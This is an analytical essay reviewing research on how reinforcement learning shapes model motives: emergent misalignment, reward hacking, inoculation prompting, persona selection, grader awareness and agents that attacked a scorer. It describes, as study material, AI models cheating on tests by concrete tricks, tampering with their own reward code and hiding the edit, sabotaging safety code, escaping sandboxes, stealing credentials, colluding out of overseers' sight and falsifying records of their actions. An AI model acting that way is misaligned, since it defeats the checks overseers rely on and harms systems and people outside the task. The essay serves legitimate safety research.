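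The order of the two rewards probably matters too. If training began with the all-or-nothing reward, the model would learn nothing about these problems in the first stage. It would start learning only when partial credit began, and no later stage would reward complete success alone. That would be path dependence in the strict sense. However, developers could then return to the all-or-nothing reward, and this extra training might make models trained in the two orders alike.

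Partial credit could lead to unwanted strategies in the same way. Suppose the coding agent never writes a lookup table of all the expected outputs, but occasionally hardcodes the expected output for one test. If the scorer gives credit for each test passed, this raises the agent's score. Training can make hardcoding more common and then extend it to more tests, until the agent uses a complete lookup table that would not have appeared in any reasonable number of samples from the starting model. A developer who found no such table before training would have good evidence that it was rare, but not that training couldn't reach it.

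### One starting model, many runs

The clearest older evidence of seed dependence comes from BERT, an early pretrained language model. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on sentences like those in training.

They then tested the models on sentences designed to detect shortcuts. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor, although both sentences contain the same words. Accuracy on these examples ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent. Some models had learned to use grammar, while others mostly checked whether the two sentences shared the same words.

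All the runs started from the same pretrained BERT. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), they differed only in the initial weights of the small output layer added for the task and in how they drew training batches. Neither the training objective nor the pretrained model was enough to predict which rule a given run would learn.

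Either side of the debate could still try to predict the proportion of runs that learn each rule, but predicting the result of a single run would also require knowing its random choices.

More training on the same data may not make the models agree. The same 2023 paper describes a later finding that the two groups lie in separate *basins*, regions of low loss with higher loss between them. Gradient descent in small steps tends to stay in the basin it has reached. Adding training examples that penalise the word-matching shortcut would be more likely to help, because it would raise the loss in one of the basins.

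Two equally good models can still score differently on a particular test, because the test may happen to contain more of the questions that one of them gets right. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) separates this luck from lasting differences in accuracy. Its experiments fine-tuned a smaller and a larger version of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger one. Removing the effect of the choice of test questions lowered the estimates to 0.21 and 2.08. Most of the variation in the smaller model therefore came from the choice of questions, while nearly all of it in the larger model came from lasting differences in accuracy. A spread from 0 to 66 per cent is much too wide to be explained by the choice of questions.

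In RL, an early chance event can also affect which answers the model trains on next. Shao and colleagues repeated their random-reward experiment with several seeds. When they removed clipping from the algorithm, some runs reached high accuracy and others got worse, although all used the same starting model and reward rule. The random rewards happened to strengthen useful behaviors in some runs and harmful ones in others.

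They also prevented clipping by making only one update for each batch of answers. These runs stayed much closer together, but they made an eighth as many updates, so they had less opportunity to drift apart. With ordinary clipping, the runs improved consistently even though the rewards were just as random, because clipping kept pushing every run towards the habits the starting model already had.

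## Fine-tuning experiments on misaligned behaviour

The 100 BERT models learned different rules from the same examples, but those rules only concerned how to compare sentences. A narrow set of fine-tuning examples can also leave open how a modern chat model treats people.

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. They then asked it selected questions unrelated to programming. About 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, for example claiming that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Betley and colleagues call this spread from a narrow fault in the training data to broad misbehaviour *emergent misalignment*.

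In a second dataset, the user asked for insecure code for educational purposes. A model trained on this dataset seemed to behave normally on the same questions, so the insecure code alone did not determine how the model behaved.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, note that experts surveyed before publication found the result highly unexpected. The paper produced the effect more cleanly by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. These models gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time, and 99 per cent of their answers were coherent, compared with 67 per cent for earlier open models. The effect appeared in three model families, and in a model with only 0.5 billion parameters.

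The size of the effect varies a lot, however. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reports that fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model on insecure code raised its average misalignment score by only about 4 percentage points. The paper used different tests from Betley and colleagues, so we can't compare the two figures directly.

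### Why training learns the general fault

At least two policies fit a dataset of bad medical advice equally well. One gives bad advice about medicine but otherwise behaves normally, and the other behaves badly in general.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, first checked that a model could learn the narrow policy. While training on bad medical advice, they penalised KL divergence from the original model on other subjects. The model gave bad medical advice but behaved normally elsewhere. So the narrow solution exists, but ordinary fine-tuning produces the general one.

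They compared the solutions on *efficiency*, which is how low the training loss gets for a given size of change to the weights, and *stability*, which is how little the loss rises when they add random noise to the solution. The general solution did better on both, although it was no better at what the data was meant to teach. It also had more influence on the model's predictions for ordinary pretraining text, which suggests that pretraining had already made this direction important.

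The two-weight example also shows why efficiency matters here. Let g be the strength of a general tendency to misbehave and n the strength of a tendency to misbehave only by giving bad medical advice. Suppose the model fits the data when 3g + 2n = 6. Fitting the data with g alone requires a change of 2, and with n alone a change of 3. Gradient descent from (0, 0) raises g by 3 for every 2 it raises n, and ends at about (1.4, 0.9). With a heavy penalty on g, it would instead end at (0, 3).

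If we then remove the penalty, nothing changes in this small model, because (0, 3) fits perfectly and the slope is zero. But a language model's loss on real text hardly ever reaches zero, so training keeps changing the model, and it again changes g faster than n. When Soligo and colleagues continued training their narrow model without the KL penalty, it moved back towards general misalignment.

This result counts against a simple version of the view that the starting point determines the outcome. The narrow model started at a good narrow solution and didn't stay there. Asking which solution training favours would have led to a better prediction. But training favours the general solution partly because of how pretraining arranged the model's weights, so counting all the policies that fit the data wouldn't have predicted this either.

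The change can also be abrupt. Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with a single *rank-1* LoRA adapter, which can push a layer's output in only one direction. That direction rotated sharply over a short stretch of training, and the tendency to give misaligned answers emerged at around the same point. A developer who tested the model just before this would have seen little warning in its answers.

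### When reward teaches the model to cheat

In the experiments above, the model learned to imitate bad answers that somebody had written. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025), a study from Anthropic, examines what happens when a model instead learns to cheat because cheating earns reward.

Anthropic began by teaching a pretrained model about three ways to cheat on programming tests: returning an object that counts as equal to anything, ending the program with a success code before the tests can fail, and altering the test report so that failures appear as passes. The training data mixed ordinary pretraining text with synthetic documents about these hacks, such as invented news articles and blog posts. In a second version, the prompt described the hacks instead. Anthropic reportedly found it very hard to get Claude to discover the hacks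 without such help, according to Yudelson and Ivanov in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*.

The model then went through RL on real Anthropic coding environments where the hacks worked. It learned to use them, and at about the same point in training its scores rose on every misalignment test. When asked a simple question about its goals, it reasoned about how to appear aligned about half the time. When it worked on the code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 per cent of attempts, though the RL had rewarded neither behaviour.

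The documents alone did not raise the misalignment score, so the RL seems to have been necessary. Safety training on chat-style prompts then made the model behave well in chat, but misalignment persisted on agentic tasks, where the model takes actions over many steps.

Does the same thing happen to other models? Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with open models, using about 70,000 synthetic documents. After RL, both of their Olmo models had learned to hack from the documents. Here are the misalignment rates for two seeds of each, in per cent:

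| Model and seed | Average over all tests | Questions from Betley and colleagues | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, seed 1 | 12.8 | 2.5 | 4 | 65 |
| Olmo 7B, seed 2 | 10.0 | 3.5 | 10 | 39 |
| Olmo 32B, seed 1 | 6.3 | 2.1 | 9 | 25 |
| Olmo 32B, seed 2 | 5.7 | 2.7 | 15 | 15 |

The averages for the two seeds are close, but the 7-billion-parameter model framed a colleague in 65 per cent of cases with one seed and 39 per cent with the other. A developer who ran the experiment only once could estimate the overall level of misbehaviour fairly well but badly misjudge which kind to expect.

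Some of the increase may not come from hacking. The 7-billion-parameter model drifted slightly towards misalignment even in a control run where the hacks didn't work. The documents alone raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score before any RL, an effect that Anthropic did not see in its own experiments.

The two GPT-OSS models never learned to hack from the documents, though both learned to when the prompt described the hacks. Either the model family or the stage of training could explain the difference from the Olmo models, because the GPT-OSS models had already been through OpenAI's post-training, while the Olmo models had only been through pretraining and a short round of SFT.

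### Hacking without broad misalignment

Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on varied coding environments with exploitable rewards, but left out the documents and the descriptions of hacks. Both models found hacks on their own. The researchers had designed one set of tasks so that no single exploit would work on all of them, but GPT-OSS got around this by replacing the program that runs the tests with a dummy that always reports success. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning first, whereas Kimi never wrote that it was going to cheat.

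The models also hacked more in new environments. But they scored about zero on the six tests from MacDiarmid and colleagues, except for one test that Kimi sometimes failed even before training. On the questions from Betley and colleagues, all scores stayed at around 1 per cent.

Yudelson and Ivanov fine-tuned both models on examples of bad behaviour, as Betley and colleagues had done, and both became broadly misaligned. The same starting model can therefore learn narrow cheating from RL and broad misbehaviour from SFT.

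One possible reason is that RL trains on the model's own answers, which shifts its outputs less than ordinary SFT does, as Shenfeld and colleagues found. An exploit that GPT-OSS writes in its usual style may need only a small change to become common, while an example written by someone else may be easier to fit by changing the model's overall character. But nobody has tested this on matched exploits, and it would not explain the strong effect at Anthropic, which also came from RL.

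Yudelson and Ivanov think the missing documents may matter too. An article about reward hacking can present several tricks as examples of one trait, and the model may link that trait to a malicious character. A model that finds the tricks separately might never make that connection. But MacDiarmid and colleagues also found broad misalignment when they put the hacks in the prompt without any documents, although the prompt may have made the same connection.

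They also consider that their runs may have been too short or badly tuned. Training on Kimi in particular did not go well.

Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and Hubinger (2026) at Anthropic have since tried a much larger version. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, they trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. In simulations based on real security incidents, the trained model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It never made an unauthorised attack before the training. After it, the model was also willing to tamper with its own reward function and to give advice on building bioweapons if that would satisfy a grader.

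Yet the model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader, or when misbehaving would not earn a high reward. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research, or sought reward beyond the current episode. They describe it as the kind of reward-seeker that Carlsmith distinguishes from schemers.

Rewarding hacks has produced a model that sabotages safety work, models with a collection of coding tricks, and a model that will do great harm for a high score but seems harmless otherwise. These studies differ in their models, environments, amounts of training and ways of introducing the hacks, so we can't tell which difference caused the different results. But they are evidence against predicting a model's motives from the fact that its training rewarded cheating.

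### Permission to cheat

A cleaner comparison changes only the prompt's instructions about cheating. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, describe a method in which developers use the training prompt to explicitly request the behaviour they don't want the model to learn. For example, if the training examples contain code written only to pass the tests, developers instruct the model to hard-code a solution that passes them. They remove this instruction when they use the model.

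MacDiarmid and colleagues told a model during RL that reward hacking was acceptable. It still hacked in more than 99 per cent of cases, but its misalignment on the other tests fell by 75 to 90 per cent. Because the environments, the reward and the hacks were the same, this drop suggests that reward alone does not determine what motives a model learns.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that a model can look aligned on ordinary tests but misbehave when the test prompt resembles the training prompt. On three datasets, inoculation prompting prevented general misalignment but left this conditional kind. The permission in the training prompt became a trigger for misbehaviour, as did some innocent prompts with a similar form.

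The same problem affects the early experiment with educational requests. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on that data and added cues from the training prompts to the test questions, the model showed significant misalignment that the original tests had missed. Qureshi's summary of an interview with the researcher Owain Evans describes a related experiment. A model trained on a mixture of harmful seafood recipes and normal recipes behaved well in general but became misaligned whenever a prompt mentioned the sea.

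To avoid the trigger, developers would need to know which prompts the model processes similarly to the training prompt. Similar wording is an incomplete guide. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* reports that a prompt is more likely to bring the behaviour back if it produces internal activity like that produced by the training prompt. Gautam and Shah (2026), in *Sealing conditional misalignment in inoculation prompting*, report that consistency training, which teaches a model to respond the same way with and without a cue, can reduce the problem using few resources.

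*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* draws a more general lesson from seven such experiments. If one group's test prompts resemble its training prompts less than the other group's do, a model in that group may seem to have avoided a trait that the test merely failed to trigger. Permission creates this difference because it adds text to the training prompts that is missing from the test prompts.

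Permission may also have to be quite specific. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* fine-tuned models on subtler reward hacks, such as code that makes a lazy attempt at the problem and adds special cases for the tests. A simple instruction to hack whenever possible hardly changed the signs of misalignment, but a long prompt adapted from the instructions used to write the examples removed them. The paper suggests that the model has to be able to recognise which behaviour the permission covers. A reader replied that a long, detailed prompt might instead reduce how much the model learns from the examples overall, which the experiment did not measure.

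If permitting the hacks makes misalignment less likely, forbidding them might make it more likely, because a model that hacks anyway is also learning to disobey. MacDiarmid and colleagues found this effect in RL. The same author could not reproduce it with SFT, and an extreme warning that only dangerously misaligned systems hack seemed to reduce misalignment slightly.

Yudelson and Ivanov could not reproduce the effect in RL either. When they added a strong prohibition halfway through training, hacking dropped briefly and then recovered. The models never mentioned the prohibition in their reasoning, so they may have learned to ignore it rather than defy it. Golechha and colleagues tried six prompts on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, and it learned to hack under all of them. On two of the tests, misalignment was highest with the prompts meant to prevent it. The effect at Anthropic was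 large, but it evidently does not carry over to every model and method.

### From flattery to tampering

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) describes an older experiment on whether a model that learns mild misbehaviour will go on to something worse. The researchers trained a model on a sequence of environments that rewarded increasingly serious kinds of gaming. In the first, the model could earn reward by agreeing with a user's political views, and in a later one by altering a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. The researchers then put the model in an environment where it could edit the code that calculated its reward, which it had never done in training.

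Denison and colleagues trained a language model on a series of tasks in which it could game the reward, starting with flattering users. The model then edited its own reward code in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or 0.14 per cent. In seven of those cases, it also changed the tests in a way that would hide the edit. A model without this training did not tamper once in 100,000 attempts. When the researchers trained the first model to stop flattering users, it tampered less often but still did so sometimes.

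The result shows that earlier training can make a rare behaviour frequent enough for RL to reinforce, as partial credit could for the coding agent's lookup table. At a rate of 45 in 32,768, tampering would occur about once in 730 attempts during an RL run that rewarded it, but at the original model's rate it might never occur.

It is weaker evidence for path dependence in the strict sense. To show path dependence, researchers would need to train another copy on the same environments in a different order, and continue training both copies until they stopped changing. A copy trained on the checklist before the flattery might have ended up tampering just as often.

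During a long run, a model can also lose a behaviour and learn it again. In several runs by Golechha and colleagues, a model learned to hack, lost almost all its reward, and then learned to hack again more reliably. The researchers don't know why. Someone who stopped such a run while its reward was low would have concluded that training had removed the hacking.

### Does training choose a character?

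Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, offer an explanation for why a narrow fault spreads. To predict text, a pretrained model has to learn how people and fictional characters of many kinds would behave. Further training then picks out and refines one of these personas, which they call the Assistant. Training on an answer makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it.

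Bayes' rule illustrates this. Suppose that before fine-tuning, the model gives a 1 per cent probability to the Assistant being malicious and 99 per cent to its being ordinary. A malicious assistant puts insecure code in half of its answers, and an ordinary one does so once in 1,000. After one unrequested example of insecure code, the probability that the Assistant is malicious rises to 0.005/(0.005 + 0.00099), or about 83 per cent. But if the user asked for insecure code, and both kinds of assistant would provide it 90 per cent of the time, the probability stays at 1 per cent. This explains why permitting the behaviour during fine-tuning can prevent the damage. Marks and colleagues compare training with such permission to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

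Marks and colleagues describe work by Wang and colleagues, who found a pattern of internal activity in a version of GPT-4o with emergent misalignment that becomes stronger as the model becomes misaligned. Artificially strengthening the pattern makes the model misbehave more, and suppressing it reduces the misbehaviour. The same pattern appears when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have increased the use of a pattern the model already had.

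Changing the pretraining data tests the starting point more directly. Marks and colleagues cite Tice and colleagues, who found that adding more descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to the data made the assistant behave worse after post-training, while adding more descriptions of well-behaved systems had the opposite effect. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that documents that discuss reward hacking without demonstrating it can either increase or decrease a model's reward hacking.

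If this account is right, a selection argument about chat models should weight motives by how readily the pretrained model can produce a character who has them. Wanting paperclips might then deserve more weight than wanting hydrogen, because there are stories about AI systems that want paperclips. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a thought about its secret goal, it completed the thought by saying the goal was to make paperclips. They find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training rewarded that goal.

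They are much less sure that personas explain everything a model does. On one view, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. On the opposite view, it is a *shoggoth*, an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. An intermediate view is that a simple mechanism switches between personas according to what training rewarded.

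Their example of the switching mechanism involves two personas, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Suppose developers train the model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to make Alice lie, or it could switch to Bob whenever someone mentions those Olympics. In the second case the system is deceptive, although neither persona lies. A researcher who studied only the personas' motives would miss the deception.

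Some observations do not fit the idea that a trained model simply continues text in character. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a message in which a user was about to flip a coin, with heads meaning a task the model likes and tails meaning one it dislikes. The model wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent, while the pretrained model was close to even across many versions of the test. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected text written as the user. This could mean that the underlying model has acquired preferences, or only that the Assistant's traits carry over into other text.

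They also warn that researchers may find patterns from pretraining easiest to interpret, which would make the evidence for personas look stronger than it is. They expect that much more RL could create more opportunities for goals that don't belong to any persona, although they did not notice the model becoming a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

### Or does reward just strengthen what works?

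The rival explanation, which doesn't require a persona, is that a model tries many things, one of them earns reward, and training makes it more common. As Marks and colleagues acknowledge, AI systems have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level from random weights, with no human examples and so no personas to select. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments in which models found some exploits by chance, were rewarded for them and then used them more.

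Yudelson and Ivanov's results fit this explanation well. They think their models learned a set of tricks plus a slight drive to use them. In a maze environment, the models could have searched the file system for the reward function and exploited it. They exploited it the few times they found it, but they seldom looked. A model with a strong general desire for reward should have looked more often, and its hacking should have increased more evenly across the tests.

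The rival explanation, that training strengthens the behaviour in the training data, can even account for part of the effect of permission. The prompt is part of the situation, so a model may learn to cheat when the prompt permits it, and conditional misalignment is roughly what we would then expect. The explanation fits the original GPT-4o result less well, because that model said that AI should enslave humans even though no reward or example encouraged it to.

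The persona account has the opposite problem, because GPT-OSS cheated openly without becoming a worse character in other respects. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post suggested that newer pretraining data contains many examples of coding agents that cheat but are otherwise harmless, so RL may now select that persona. This seems possible for Kimi, though the commenter thought it unlikely for GPT-OSS. The suggestion also shows how easily the persona account can explain a result after the fact. Unless researchers say beforehand which personas a model has and how likely each is, almost any outcome will fit some persona.

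Jan Betley combines the two explanations in *RL creates split personas* (2026), though he stresses that he is offering a way of thinking, not new experiments. He argues that rewarding a hack in a coding task teaches the model both that hacking is acceptable in general and that it is acceptable in tasks like this one. Other training, such as safety training in chat, then cancels the general lesson but leaves much of the specific one.

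Suppose each hacked coding task adds 1 to a model's general tendency to cheat and 1 to its tendency to cheat when coding, while each safety example subtracts 1 from the general tendency. After 100 of each, the general tendency is back to 0, but the coding tendency is 100. The model will pass a test of its character in conversation but cheat on a hard programming task. This resembles what happened when MacDiarmid and colleagues added chat-style safety training.

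Betley admits that this does not really explain why models reason more about graders as RL continues. A single motive to please the grader would explain that more naturally, and would also fit the model trained by Qi and colleagues. OpenAI can test for such a motive by using synthetic documents to change what a model believes the grader rewards. If the model wants reward, its behaviour should change with the belief. But it might also change because the model assumes that users want what the grader rewards. The researchers therefore set the grader's preferences against those of another authority and see which the model follows.

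The explanations also lead to different advice for developers. If reward strengthens whatever works, the main remedy is to find and fix the exploitable environments. If the same flawed reward can produce several different motives, developers may be able to influence which one the model learns. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes instilling a fairly harmless desire for reward in advance, so that any hacking in RL strengthens that desire rather than something like a wish for long-term power. This would work only if training can reach the instilled motive more easily than the dangerous ones and the motive stays in place during a long run. The narrow medical model gives reason to doubt the second condition, since it moved back towards general misalignment once the penalty was removed.

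## What large training runs and deployed models show

If heavy RL makes a model's behaviour depend more on reward and less on its starting point, we should see this in the largest RL runs, where the model's original motives have the most time to weaken. Only a few companies can afford these runs, and most of what we know about them comes from those companies or from evaluators they have invited.

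### Reasoning about the grader

The best-documented case is an experimental stretch of RL in the training of OpenAI's o3 model. This RL targeted capabilities and came before any safety training. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported how *checkpoints* (copies of the model saved during the run) behaved on alignment tests, such as whether the model would falsify a log to avoid a penalty. Early in the run, 2 per cent of the model's attempts included a remark that it might be in an alignment test. Late in the run, 20.6 per cent did, although the training included no alignment tasks. On tests of engineering ability, the figure stayed at zero.

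In March 2026, OpenAI examined the same run for *metagaming*, a wider category that covers any reasoning about grading, reward or monitoring that goes outside the task's scenario. Metagaming rose on the engineering tests too. It also rose on the log test, where the model's reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. The increase depended on incentives. In one test, the model learns that a high score will block its deployment, and its awareness of being evaluated grew considerably over the run. When it learned instead that a low score would block deployment, there was no such growth.

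So RL on capabilities taught the model a way of thinking that carried over to situations it hadn't trained on, as the argument for general motives predicts. The model's behaviour changed much less. In a test where it could lie to a safety board about its answers to a survey, the rate of misaligned actions fluctuated but ended near where it began. Successful reward hacking also stayed very rare throughout this part of training, and OpenAI found no sign of a malicious persona. In Anthropic's production-RL study, by contrast, broad misbehaviour appeared as a model learned to reward hack. Thinking about graders can evidently become common without much successful cheating, perhaps because it also helps a model earn reward honestly, just as a programmer may write better code by considering what hidden tests will check.

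### Does behaviour follow the belief?

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured a model's actions rather than its reasoning, because a model can reason about a grader and then ignore it. Using the synthetic documents described earlier, they trained one copy of a checkpoint to believe that graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way of writing a loop in Python) but OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. They trained a second copy to believe the reverse. The *grader gap* is how much more often the first copy writes comprehensions than the second.

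Suppose the two copies of an early checkpoint write comprehensions 62 and 58 per cent of the time, and the two copies of a late checkpoint write them 85 and 35 per cent. The gap has grown from 4 points to 50. The average is 60 per cent in both cases, so the model's original tendency to write comprehensions cancels out, and the gap reflects only its response to the documents.

In checkpoints from an o3 capabilities run, the gap tended to grow as RL went on. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap stayed small and fairly flat. This makes it unlikely that later checkpoints had simply become more obedient to everyone, or better at absorbing documents. The same pattern appeared in a test of honesty, where the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then finds that it can't finish the task without it.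 Whether the late checkpoint kept its promise depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded, while the early checkpoint's behaviour depended on it much less.

I think this is the best evidence we have that heavy RL can make a model's behaviour follow reward more closely. It doesn't measure how much of the starting point survives, because the method subtracts any habit that both copies share. It also comes from only one developer's model.

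Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack, built on GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5. On comprehensions, the GPT-OSS hacker had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Training changed the Kimi model's gap far less. This may be entirely because the Kimi model had learned to hack less thoroughly, though a critic of global selection reasoning could attribute the difference to the starting models.

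### What safety training changes

Developers don't release a model straight after capabilities training. OpenAI compared the last checkpoint of the o3 run with the model it deployed, and the results differ a great deal from one test to another. The figures are percentages of attempts:

| Test | Metagaming, before and after | Misaligned actions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9 → 2.7 | 95.2 → 0.7 |
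| Failing a test on purpose | 23.5 → 54.5 | 1.7 → 10.8 |
| Claiming to have finished an impossible coding task | 62.1 → 58.3 | not given |

The first row may reflect a real success. But a model that acts on its beliefs about the grader could also get through safety training by changing only those beliefs, for example by learning that graders dislike falsified logs. The model might also have stopped writing down its thoughts about graders. OpenAI is still working on ways to tell these possibilities apart.

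A model can track a grader without mentioning it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a training episode in which the model used macros although the task prohibited them, then added a variable stating that it had used none. Its written reasoning never mentioned a grader, but a tool that translates the model's internal activity into words described the variable as a signal to possible checkers. Anthropic did not test whether this internal activity affected what the model wrote.

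Later measurements are hard to compare. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's monitor detected grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled RL episodes for Claude Opus 4.8. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog, relays a figure of about 24 per cent for the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, with 6 per cent of episodes actively exploitative. The 24 per cent figure covers only coding environments with a high risk of grader gaming, so the difference between the two measurements doesn't show a rise. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models, though with only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

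Metagaming seems to be rare in ordinary use. In samples of real traffic, OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01 per cent of internal coding conversations and 0.03 per cent of ChatGPT turns.

### A score that depends on how cheating counts

In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its *time horizon* (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in some attempts by extracting hidden source code that revealed the answer, or by adding code to its early submissions to expose the hidden tests.

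METR's usual method counts cheating as failure, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success gives over 270 hours. Excluding the attempts with cheating gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement.

The third figure is uncertain because throwing out those attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that affect the estimate most. This fits the formula for RL with a KL penalty, which predicts cheating mainly on problems the agent can't solve honestly. But GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved those tasks without cheating, and METR believes that prompts and exact task wording affect how often models cheat.

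The evidence is mixed on whether more RL leads to more cheating. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. But on a set of impossible coding problems, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview hacked slightly less often than its earlier models, although it was more capable than any of them.

Anthropic also reviewed several hundred thousand transcripts from the training of Mythos Preview. The model sometimes got around network restrictions to download data that let it skip the work. It tried this in about 0.05 per cent of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01 per cent, and it seldom tried even where doing so might have helped. A long run would still include some successes for training to reinforce. The behaviour may have stayed rare because Anthropic penalised it or fixed the gap in the restrictions, or because other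 habits already earned most of the reward. An average over the run also doesn't show whether the behaviour was becoming more common.

### An attack directed at a scorer

In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

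The agents that first looked for ways to cheat had usually been given an impossible task by accident. Within hours they had a method for producing the answer to any task. But they believed the scorer would also check how they got the answer, so they tried to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. METR judged that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", and less by a wish to steal answers.

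As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check the agents were worried about, so they could have submitted their answers and passed. If they had simply been in the habit of taking whatever shortcut earns reward, they would have stopped there, but they kept going because of a false belief about the grader. That fits Højmark and colleagues' experiments, in which behaviour depends on what the model believes about reward.

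Some details fit less well with a model that cares only about its own score. Some agents ran experiments that put their own task at risk to get information for the others, although many of them thought they had already been disqualified and had little to lose. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary published under the same title, adds that the agents seldom seemed to want to deceive humans, even when they tampered with records of their own actions.

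We know much less about how training produced this behaviour. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. If this cooperation earned reward, the agents may have learned part of their July behaviour in training. But the investigation's scope excluded those earlier incidents. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report, and the investigators had to use often unreliable AI systems to read most of the transcripts. An unreleased internal model carried out most of the activity in the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol carried out about 5 per cent.

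### Why do different companies' models cheat alike?

Kirgis (2025), in *A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs*, gives two examples of agents taking shortcuts. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 came across a benchmark's dataset in a web search and looked up the answer. DeepSeek V3 was supposed to reproduce a paper's results, but it couldn't get a file to work and answered with a hard-coded value. Including GPT-5.6 Sol, models from three developers have taken shortcuts.

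The similar behaviour of these three models is weaker evidence of convergence than it would be if they had started independently. A defender of global selection reasoning could argue that reward led them to behave alike despite their different weights and training, but they didn't begin very far apart. Developers pretrain on overlapping text, which includes plenty of advice on gaming tests and code with hard-coded answers. They also train models on text from other models, as Anthropic says it did for Mythos Preview.

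Anthropic took transcripts in which the finished Mythos Preview had misbehaved, cut them off just before the unwanted action, and had both the pretrained and finished models continue them. The finished model cheated on tasks and overstepped its instructions more often than the pretrained model, but it concealed things and took destructive actions somewhat less often. In some cases, Anthropic could trace a change to training data that had reinforced very similar behaviour.

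This suggests that post-training doesn't simply preserve the tendencies learned in pretraining. But the transcripts came from the finished model's failures, which probably exaggerates the increase in cheating and makes the fall in destructive actions more impressive. Anthropic also warns that the opening of a transcript may already contain subtle misbehaviour for the pretrained model to continue, and that it is hard to say how a pretrained model would naturally behave as a coding agent.

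Assistant-like behavior also doesn't establish that a character learned from text has survived training. Even when these models misbehave, they mostly act like assistants with a job to finish. Anthropic reports that the unwanted actions its monitoring flagged in Mythos 5.1 were aimed at completing the user's task and did not serve any independent goal. That character could explain this behavior, but training also rewards finishing the user's task, so a model that had lost every trace of the character might behave in much the same way.

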